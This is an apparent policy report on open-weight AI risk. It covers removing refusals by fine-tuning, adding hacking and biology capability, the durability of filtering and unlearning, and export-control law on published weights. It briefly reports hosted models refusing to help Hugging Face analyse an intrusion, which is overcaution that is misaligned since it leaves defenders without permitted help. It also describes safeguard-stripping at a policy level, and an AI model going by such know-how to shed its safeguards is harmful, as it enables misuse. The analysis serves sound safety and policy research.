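An attacker may want a model to stop refusing requests or to become better at something. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that stopping refusals is usually quick and cheap. OpenAI brought gpt-oss's refusal rate close to zero with little loss of general ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so an attacker can download one without paying for the fine-tuning.

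Adding capability usually takes more data, computing power and skill, but the gains can be large. In August 2026 Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that the company attributed GLM-5.3's improvement to post-training, the training that follows a model's original training on text. GLM-5.3 scored 50 per cent higher on Z.AI's own coding test and got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had let it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of two leading American hosted models. Few attackers have a developer's staff and chips, but the base model could support more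 capability than GLM-5.2's scores showed.

To measure the two changes separately, evaluators need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The difference between that version and the released model shows the effect of refusals, and any improvement from further training shows added capability. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, used several versions of a hosted model in this way for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI supplied one with full safeguards, one without the external filters that screen for biological misuse, and one with no biological safeguards. An early version without the filters rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, but the new refusals didn't show that the model knew any less.

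### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 and tested the larger of its two versions, gpt-oss-120b. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the attacker, OpenAI used its own most effective methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

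For biology, the researchers removed the model's refusals, trained it on specialist questions and improved its use of a web browser. They compared the modified model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that did not refuse. The o3 version represented what an attacker might get by evading a hosted model's safeguards.

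| Biology test | What it covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
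| TroubleshootingBench | Faults in unpublished protocols that scientists had used themselves | Worse | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned model did worse than experts at finding faults in protocols, even with extra training aimed at that skill. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the model performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

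For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks a program's security to find a hidden piece of text. It trained the model on 264 of them and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. It also ran a harder test on five "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attacker has to link many steps together. After training, the model's score on the professional challenges was slightly higher, but by no more than chance could explain, and it was still below o3's. On the ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

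Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain in cybersecurity. The released model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse the web 74 per cent of the time, and browsing produced useful information only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as running out of time or giving up on a promising approach too early, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these areas.

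An attacker can also make repeated attempts. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers, but would probably expose an intruder on a live network.

OpenAI's threshold for concern is "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, and this finding contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

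Outsiders could check only part of this reasoning. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it adopted nine. Only recommendations feasible within 14 business days were in scope. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones. The sixth was to set clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them, so METR could not tell how close the model had come to them. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, and companies that retrain a model for legitimate work. For example, a biology start-up might greatly improve gpt-oss and then publish the new weights for anyone to use.

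The study may have underestimated what an attacker could do. OpenAI used fairly small training sets and basic tools, and it did not try restoring the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data. It also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models for harm. This probably made gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was, which matters if officials judge a release by its marginal risk.

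### Tests of models from 2026

OpenAI's results describe models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have improved greatly since. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two 2026 open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading hosted models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

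A month after GLM-5.2 came out, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts each, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17, with Kimi K3 completing the whole attack once. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

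Kimi K3 did less well at writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

Neither assessment reports fine-tuning the models for harm, so they show the starting point of the adaptability curve but little about its slope. UK AISI says its method probably understates the open-weight models' maximum capability slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. GLM-5.3's gains soon after the tests suggest that the gap may be more than slight for an actor with a developer's resources.

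The British institute also reported running costs, which belong in any estimate of an attacker's budget. One long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

### Making adaptation expensive

If developers cannot prevent harmful adaptation, they may still be able to make it harder. Henderson and colleagues proposed training models so that adapting them to a harmful task would be no easier than starting from scratch. An attacker would need more examples, more computation or both, while adapting the models to harmless uses would remain easy. In a small experiment, they largely prevented a language model from learning to identify people's gender, without making it worse at classifying their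 professions.

An export control on a specialised tool is much less effective if people can easily adapt an uncontrolled model to do the same job. In 2020, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted certain software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite images, but only if the software has four specific features. Someone later showed an easy way to adapt CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to analyse satellite images using only open-source software.

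The most durable defence so far is to remove hazardous material from the data before the original training, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this for dangerous biological knowledge. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, but it also discarded many harmless documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that undoing the effect took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. That is orders of magnitude more computation than it takes to undo safeguards added after the original training.

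Even so, the computation is cheap. If the same number of tokens would restore the knowledge in a model with 50 billion active parameters, the standard approximation gives 6 × 50 billion × 305 million, or about 9 × 10^19 operations. One H100 chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in under three days, at a cost of about $190 if the chip rents for $3 an hour. The data would be a greater obstacle, since the attacker would have to find 305 million tokens of relevant material, roughly the length of 2,000 books, and recognise what was worth including.

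Filtering must also be strict enough to work. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology data sets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had made no such reduction. Casper and colleagues suggest that removing whole fields of science works better than removing niche topics. It is unclear whether filtering can separate material on attack from material on defence in cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues point out that a user can also give a filtered model hazardous information, for instance through a connected database.

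Capabilities removed by filtering training data have proved easier to restore in biological models trained on protein sequences than in models trained on ordinary text. In work published by UK AISI, Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting properties of viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, while largely keeping their ability with other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and cost about $80 in rented H100 time even for the largest models. Filtering therefore offers little protection from someone who already has the relevant sequences. Scale AI also found that safeguards on open biological models did not reliably remove dangerous knowledge.

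Developers can also try to make a trained model resist tampering, or try to remove knowledge from it through "unlearning". Tse and colleagues report that unlearning has tended to hide knowledge without removing it. In some cases, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated the best unlearning methods. Tamper-resistant training looks promising, but developers have struggled to make it robust.

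Tests can easily make these defences look more durable than they are, as Qi, Wei and colleagues showed with several case studies in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). A defence that survives one kind of fine-tuning may fail against another, so a claim that removing it costs $10,000 means only that the evaluation team found no cheaper way.

### From test scores to laboratory work

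Biology tests mostly measure what a model can write. Making a biological weapon also requires practical skill, and a novice may fail even with good instructions. OpenAI defines High in terms of help for novices, but its question sets measured that help only indirectly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. A model that does well on written tests may therefore give little practical help.

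The trial does not rule out a moderate benefit, because studies of this size can miss one when few people succeed. If 5 per cent of unaided novices finished the work and AI help doubled that rate, researchers would expect roughly four successes without AI and eight with it in groups of about 76 people, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The trial also provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

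UK AISI's results suggest the opposite. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI models made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than the internet alone did. Both findings could be right, since writing a feasible protocol is only part of recreating a virus. The institute's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. These successes are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison unless researchers know how many novices would have succeeded without AI.

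### What a useful measurement has to state

An adaptability score is hard to interpret without details of how evaluators obtained it. They should state at least the following:

- **Attacker.** Zhang proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI described its attacker's skill, infrastructure and money but set no time limit.
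- **Budget.** This should cover staff, data collection and repeated attempts as well as computing time. A method that works once in 367 attempts may be affordable for one purpose and useless for another.
- **Data.** Evaluators should say whether the attacker already has the necessary data. The $80 figure for protein models assumes access to the missing sequences.
- **Tools.** Evaluators should list any browser, database or other software that they connected to the model.
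- **Date.** The same budget will probably buy more harmful capability a year later.
- **Gain over the unmodified model.** Evaluators should report the effects of removing refusals and adding capability separately.

Suppose evaluators report that in March 2027 three engineers with no biology training spent six weeks and $50,000 adapting an open-weight model. Using public data and a web browser, the engineers raised the model's score on a troubleshooting test from 30 to 41 per cent. Removing refusals accounted for 4 of those 11 percentage points. A regulator could compare that result with another model's, or ask what a better-funded team might achieve.

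The result would still apply only to people who have to adapt the model themselves. Tse and colleagues warn that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the new version for people who could not have made it. If someone posted the engineers' weights online, anyone with suitable hardware could have a model that scores 41 per cent just by downloading and running it.

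## Does a capability matter if it is available elsewhere?

Refusing to license a dangerous model achieves little if the buyer can download an equally capable one from somebody else. Export control law addresses this with a foreign availability test. AI developers use a similar idea, marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

### What the government has to find

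In 1977 the U.S. Congress told the President not to control exports for national security reasons if foreign suppliers offered comparable goods in significant quantities, unless lifting the control would harm national security. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a stricter 1988 amendment barred national security controls that the United States imposed alone, except where officials had determined that comparable goods were not available abroad.

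ECRA, which replaced that statute in 2018, is milder. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) states as US policy that controls imposed by one country alone on items widely available abroad are "generally" less effective, and that the government should limit their use. The Commerce Department must have a process for assessing whether foreign items are good enough and plentiful enough to make a control ineffective. If they are, the department needs "a mechanism to address that disparity", but it doesn't have to lift the control.

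The existing process is in Part 768 of the EAR, which still cites the repealed statute as its authority. It applies only to national security controls, so an exporter cannot use it to challenge a control that exists for another reason, such as preventing the spread of chemical weapons. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, officials must find all of the following:

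- **Available in fact.** The country makes the item itself or can get it from a third country.
- **Foreign source.** The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** For countries such as China and Russia, the supply must be large enough to meet their military needs, so that American sales would not contribute significantly to their military potential.
- **Comparable quality.** The foreign item matches the controlled one in function, technological approach, performance, service life and any other attribute relevant to the reason for the control.

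Exporters can support a claim that a product is available abroad with catalogues, sales receipts, eyewitness reports or a sample of the foreign product. The Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide on the claim. If the Secretary finds that the product is available, the Secretary lifts the control or approves the disputed licence, unless the President overrides the finding on national security grounds. After an override, the government must negotiate with the supplier's government to cut off the foreign supply. If the talks fail, the override can last no more than 18 months.

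### A rarely used procedure

Exporters have seldom won foreign availability claims. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988) reports that the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments by July 1987 and completed nine. It lifted controls in two cases, on automatic wafer saws and on a type of infrared laser detector. In three others, it decided that existing rules did not require a licence, and in the remaining four it found no foreign availability. The completed cases took 16 months on average, rather than the 90 days envisaged in the law. Evidence was hard to get, and Commerce was reluctant to publish findings that the Defense Department opposed. Commerce officials told GAO that Defense often disputed findings of foreign availability but had never opposed a negative finding.

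The procedure later fell into near disuse. In an undated paperwork notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects only two respondents, who would each spend 255 hours on a claim. Part 768 still lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO allies, alongside Russia and China as "controlled countries".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists only one assessment on its web page about the procedure. It followed a claim in July 2014 by the trade association SEMI that China was producing its own plasma etching machines, which cut fine patterns into chips. BIS officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a chip factory that used a Chinese machine. In February 2015, BIS announced in the Federal Register (2015) that the machines met every criterion and that the American control was therefore ineffective.

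This finding did not completely lift the export control on the machines. The United States shared the control with the other Wassenaar states, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafted a proposal asking them to remove it. In the meantime, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the machines eligible for a licence exception for civil end users.

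### From foreign availability to marginal risk

Several AI companies make a comparable judgement about their own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI says it would still keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

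Comparing a model with what is available elsewhere makes most sense for an attacker who needs only one good model. It makes less sense for accidents, because a chatbot that gives bad medical advice does more harm as more people use it, whatever other chatbots do. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards by showing that a competitor had killed more people.

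The quality requirement carries over to AI fairly well. It covers any attribute relevant to the reason for the control, so officials could compare two models' capabilities after fine-tuning as well as on release. They would need to put equal effort into adapting both models, which Wallace and colleagues did not do when they compared gpt-oss with its rivals.

The quantity requirement doesn't apply to published AI models, because a single model is enough for every buyer in the world. Quantity matters for physical goods such as etching machines. If a country's arms industry needs 400 of them and the foreign manufacturer can build 50 a year, an American control can still hold the industry back for years. With a published model, the scarce item is the hardware needed to run it. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model, so many people who can download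 it would have to rent computing power to use it.

Part 768's remedy, negotiating with foreign governments to end the supply, also fails once a model's weights are published. A foreign government can agree to stop its manufacturers from selling etching machines, and BIS can restore a control if the foreign supply ends. With published weights, negotiators could at best prevent the release of future models, because people would keep their copies of the existing ones.

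### Two theories of control

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two theories a government could use to decide which models to control. Under the first, it controls a model only if the model materially expands what an adversary could already do. Under the second, it controls any model with a sensitive capability, even if the capability is available elsewhere. Writing three days after the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models, Hoefer could not tell which theory the government was applying. The R Street Institute, a think tank, used the first theory to object that the technique behind the government's concern also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained uncontrolled.

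The argument for controlling only what an adversary cannot get elsewhere is that other controls do harm without denying the adversary anything. American companies lose customers to foreign suppliers, allies lose access, and licensing officers spend time on models that would give an adversary nothing new. Nearly every advanced model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so a government that ignored availability might end up controlling them all.

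The case for controlling any sensitive capability is that, as Hoefer writes, "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". By the time officials can prove that a model offers something new, it may be too late to act. They may also wrongly conclude that an equivalent exists, because that judgement requires up-to-date knowledge of models all over the world. Officials can lift a mistaken control the following month, but they can't undo the publication of a model's weights.

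Checking one model for a capability is also much easier than comparing it with every alternative. Hoefer expects agencies to favour the broader theory for this reason, whether or not it is right. He notes that the government already tests advanced models but has no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

The argument from irreversibility is much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If officials later find that they underestimated a hosted model, the provider can withdraw it, although the provider cannot recover answers that customers have saved or used to train other models. Officials can therefore rely more on availability elsewhere when they assess hosted access than when they assess a release of weights.

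### Ten releases of 3 per cent

Suppose regulators score the most harmful capability anyone can download at 100, and treat a new release as significant only if it beats the best available model by more than 5 per cent. Ten developers then publish models in turn, each 3 per cent better than the last. None of the releases counts as significant, but the gains compound, so the tenth model scores about 134. After 24 releases the score would have doubled.

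Harm may not rise as smoothly as the score. If a novice needed a model that scores at least 120 to carry out an attack, the seventh release would be the first to make the attack possible, but it would look no more significant than the sixth. The steps may also be too small to detect. A test with a margin of error of 5 per cent could not reliably show that any of the ten models was better than the one before.

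Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" effect. Keeping the baseline fixed prevents it. If regulators compared every model with the original score of 100, the second release, at 106, would exceed the 5 per cent limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline is the world without modern AI systems, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available and so rises with each release.

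Under Part 768, an exporter who has been refused a licence can ask for approval on the ground that the buyer could get the item elsewhere. But the rules do not let exporters defeat a control through a series of small approvals that together supply a country with all it needs. A similar rule for AI would have to add up gains in capability instead of numbers of machines.

A developer could reply that the baseline would rise anyway. If it withheld the fourth model in the series, another developer might publish an equally good one a month later, and the score would still reach 134. Restrictions by one country may also drive users to suppliers elsewhere, as *The Open Weight Paradox* argues.

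The reply is strong when rivals are close behind and outside the government's reach. But all ten developers could make the same argument, and if they all acted on it, they would together cause the rise that each called inevitable. Rivals' progress may also depend on the release, since they can build on published weights or train their own models on the released model's answers. Where the reply holds, withholding a model only delays access to the capability, and the value of that delay depends on who has to wait.

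### Who has to wait?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model of three groups to analyse whether a capability matters if it is available elsewhere. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can look for substitutes by stealing weights, imitating a hosted model or using a foreign release. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, often lack those options. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

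Each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant average rate per year, written λ. The average wait is 1/λ years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the developer withholds its model, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is:

chance of still waiting = e^(−λt)

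Publishing the weights removes the wait, so this is also how much publication raises the group's chance of having the capability at that date. After one year, the baseline rates give:

| Group | Has a substitute anyway | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Opportunistic attackers, if they have almost no other source | Close to 0% | Nearly 100 percentage points |

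Commey's main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. This result does not show that publication is the better policy. The last row of the table may outweigh the others, and if defenders find substitutes faster, publication helps adversaries more. For example, with rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries' expected capability after one year as it adds to defenders'.

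Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. To rank them, Commey adds up the benefits of access over time, subtracts the expected harm, gives less weight to later years, and deducts a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Harm depends on opportunistic misuse and on the capability gap between adversaries and defenders.

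Early access works only if defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In the baseline, deployment takes about five months on average. A six-month head start then succeeds about 60 per cent of the time and a one-year head start about 70 per cent. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only about 72 per cent of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first.

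Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is right. The share for controlled access moved between 7.7 and 32.3 per cent when Commey narrowed or widened the ranges of the assumptions. Nobody has measured the rates at which real adversaries and defenders find substitutes.

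The model also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently of each other. That assumption poorly fits the case that matters most for foreign availability, in which a rival publishes comparable weights and everyone can download them on the same day. Commey also treats access as all or nothing, although a substitute may be good at finding software flaws and poor at exploiting them.

The most useful lesson for export control is that officials need to assess availability separately for each group of potential users. Under Part 768, the quantity available abroad is sufficient if it meets a country's military needs. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has built or stolen an equivalent model that nobody else can get. Withholding the American model would not weaken that service, but it could still keep the capability from criminals. In this case, Commey favours publishing with safeguards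 only if the gains to defenders and other users outweigh the added misuse and the irreversible losses.

Restrictions have already hindered a defender. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating an intrusion into its systems. The hosted models it tried first refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines.

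### How far behind are open-weight models?

The delay that a control on a closed model can buy depends partly on how soon an open-weight model catches up. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects this and earlier measurements:

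| Published | What Epoch AI measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The later two figures cover particular skills, so the figures do not show that the gap doubled in a year. The October figure is within the four to seven months that UK AISI reported for cybersecurity in July. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train their models on public questions.

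A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. According to Epoch AI, the four-month gap in May was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But attackers can do a lot with the models they already have. In another test, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

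The gap is only a rough guide to how long a control would delay a particular adversary. A state agency might steal a closed model's weights within weeks, while a small criminal group might need a year to find the hardware and skill to use an open-weight equivalent.

The Part 768 process is also too slow for AI. Suppose the government controls a closed model in January and a foreign developer publishes an equivalent in July. A company that immediately claimed foreign availability could wait until November for a decision, even if officials met their four-month deadline. If the decision took 16 months, the average in the 1980s, the company would wait until November of the following year.

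## What can be controlled once model weights are published?

US export controls stop applying to most software once somebody makes it public. Posting a model's weights for anyone to download therefore takes them outside the control list and most of the catch-all clauses, however easily someone could adapt the model to do harm.

### The publication exemption

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is outside the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Libraries, public websites, open conferences and subscriptions that anyone can buy all count. The clauses on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons cover only items subject to the EAR, so they don't cover published weights. BIS left published weights out of entry 4E091 for the same reason.

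Catch-all clauses would be hard to apply after a release, because people who download a public file don't state an end use and may get the file from someone other than the developer. BIS also has no licence to revoke, because nobody needed one.

Before release, weights are an ordinary item under the EAR. A developer that sends them to a foreign tester a week before release has exported them, although it needs a licence only if a list entry or another clause applies. Leaks are harder to classify, because section 734.7 does not specify who must make the material public. Meta released its first Llama model in 2023 only to applicants who accepted its terms. Henderson and colleagues recount that the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

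The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) also exempts technology and software "in the public domain", which again means available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright does not count as such a restriction. The GNU Project, which campaigns for free software, reads the exemption as covering its programs in *The Wassenaar Arrangement*. It is less clear whether the exemption covers models whose licences ban certain uses. A ban on military use probably leaves the exemption intact, because it limits what people do with the weights, not whether they may pass them on. The exemption probably doesn't apply if the licence forbids redistribution.

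The EU list has the same exemption, in the general notes to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). But those notes limit only what the list controls, and the EU's catch-all clause in Article 4 covers unlisted items. On the wording alone, an EU authority might be able to require authorisation for a public release if it told the developer that the weights may be intended for a weapons programme. It is unclear whether any authority would try this.

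The exemption exists partly for practical reasons. Privacy International's *Open-source software* explains that governments consider whether they can effectively control an item's export before listing it, and free software is very hard to control. In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech is another reason, and it became important in the encryption disputes of the 1990s.

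### Encryption code

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The US government controlled its export because foreign armies and terrorists could use it to hide their communications from American intelligence.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that cannot practically be reversed. He thought this absurd, because anyone could build an encryption system from a public hash function. His program Snuffle did this in less than four printed pages of source code, so he had in effect shown that an uncontrolled item was highly adaptable.

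The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a paper about it and a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that source code is speech and later struck down the encryption rules, which had by then moved to the Commerce Department. In May 1999, an appeal panel upheld her decision by two votes to one.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, the majority first reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers to run, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government answered that code can also control a machine. The majority replied that expression does not lose the protection it would otherwise have because it also has a function.

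Second, the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. They had no deadline once they referred an application to the President, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The panel left open two questions that matter for model weights. It took no position on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly and people rarely read. It also acknowledged a narrow exception, which the government had not tried to use, for publications that would directly and immediately endanger national security.

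Less than five months after the ruling, in September 1999, the court's judges voted to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 Judge Patel ruled that he lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue. The case left no binding appeals ruling, though people often cite it for the principle that code is speech.

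Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption code on his course website to show students how computers work, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* (2001). The trial judge ruled against him in 1998, finding that people overwhelmingly export such code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas", according to Internet Library's summary. The Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed the ruling in 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code. But its opinion, published on Justia, did not decide whether the export licensing rules were lawful. The court sent that question back to the trial court because the rules had changed.

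Published encryption software is still a partial exception to section 734.7, because it remains subject to the EAR unless its source code is public and meets certain conditions. The government first required permission, then for years mainly required an email giving BIS and the National Security Agency the code's web address. Since 2021, only code that uses non-standard encryption methods has needed the email.

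### Gun files

In 2012 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files that let people make working plastic guns or gun parts on 3D printers. According to *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), the State Department warned the group in May 2013 that it might have exported controlled data without authorisation. The group took the files down, then sued in 2015.

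The trial judge refused to suspend the controls while the case continued, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the refusal in 2016. Its judges reasoned that any files posted in the meantime would stay online forever, even if the group eventually lost. They did not decide whether the controls violated free speech.

The State Department settled in June 2018 and agreed to let the group publish, but further litigation followed. In 2020 the government transferred control of the files to the Commerce Department, but a court challenge delayed the change until May 2021. In March 2023 the Texas judge dismissed the group's claims against the State Department because that department no longer regulated the files, which left him nothing to stop. The Commerce Department was not a party to the case. After a decade of dispute, these federal export cases had still not settled whether the government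 may require a licence to post a gun file.

The Commerce Department's rule is now another exception in section 734.7. It covers files posted online that are "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun, or its frame or receiver. BIS can therefore keep an item under control after it is published, and in principle it could write such a rule for model weights.

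Copying the gun rule's wording would not work well for model weights, however. A gun file is ready if a machine can use it to make the weapon. A language model that still refuses weapons questions is arguably not ready, though a skilled user might remove the refusals in an afternoon. A rule for weights would need to specify how much further work a model must require to fall outside the control, which means measuring the model's adaptability.

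### Controls on people

After a release, the US government can still control what Americans do with the weights. Section 744.6 of the EAR bars a "U.S. person" from supporting certain foreign weapons programmes without a licence, even with items that are not subject to the EAR. CSET explains that the term covers citizens, permanent residents, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

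eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* covers support for programmes involving nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, certain chemical plants, and military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" such a programme. Suppose an engineer in Texas downloads a Chinese open-weight model and fine-tunes it for a foreign laboratory that she knows is making a biological weapon. She would need a licence, even though anyone may download the model and no American helped to build it. Officials would apply the same "material contribution" test to her work as to an export.

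In the same section, a separate paragraph on Chinese chipmaking exempts published information. The drafters added that this exemption does not narrow the weapons rules, which supports reading those rules as covering work with open-weight models.

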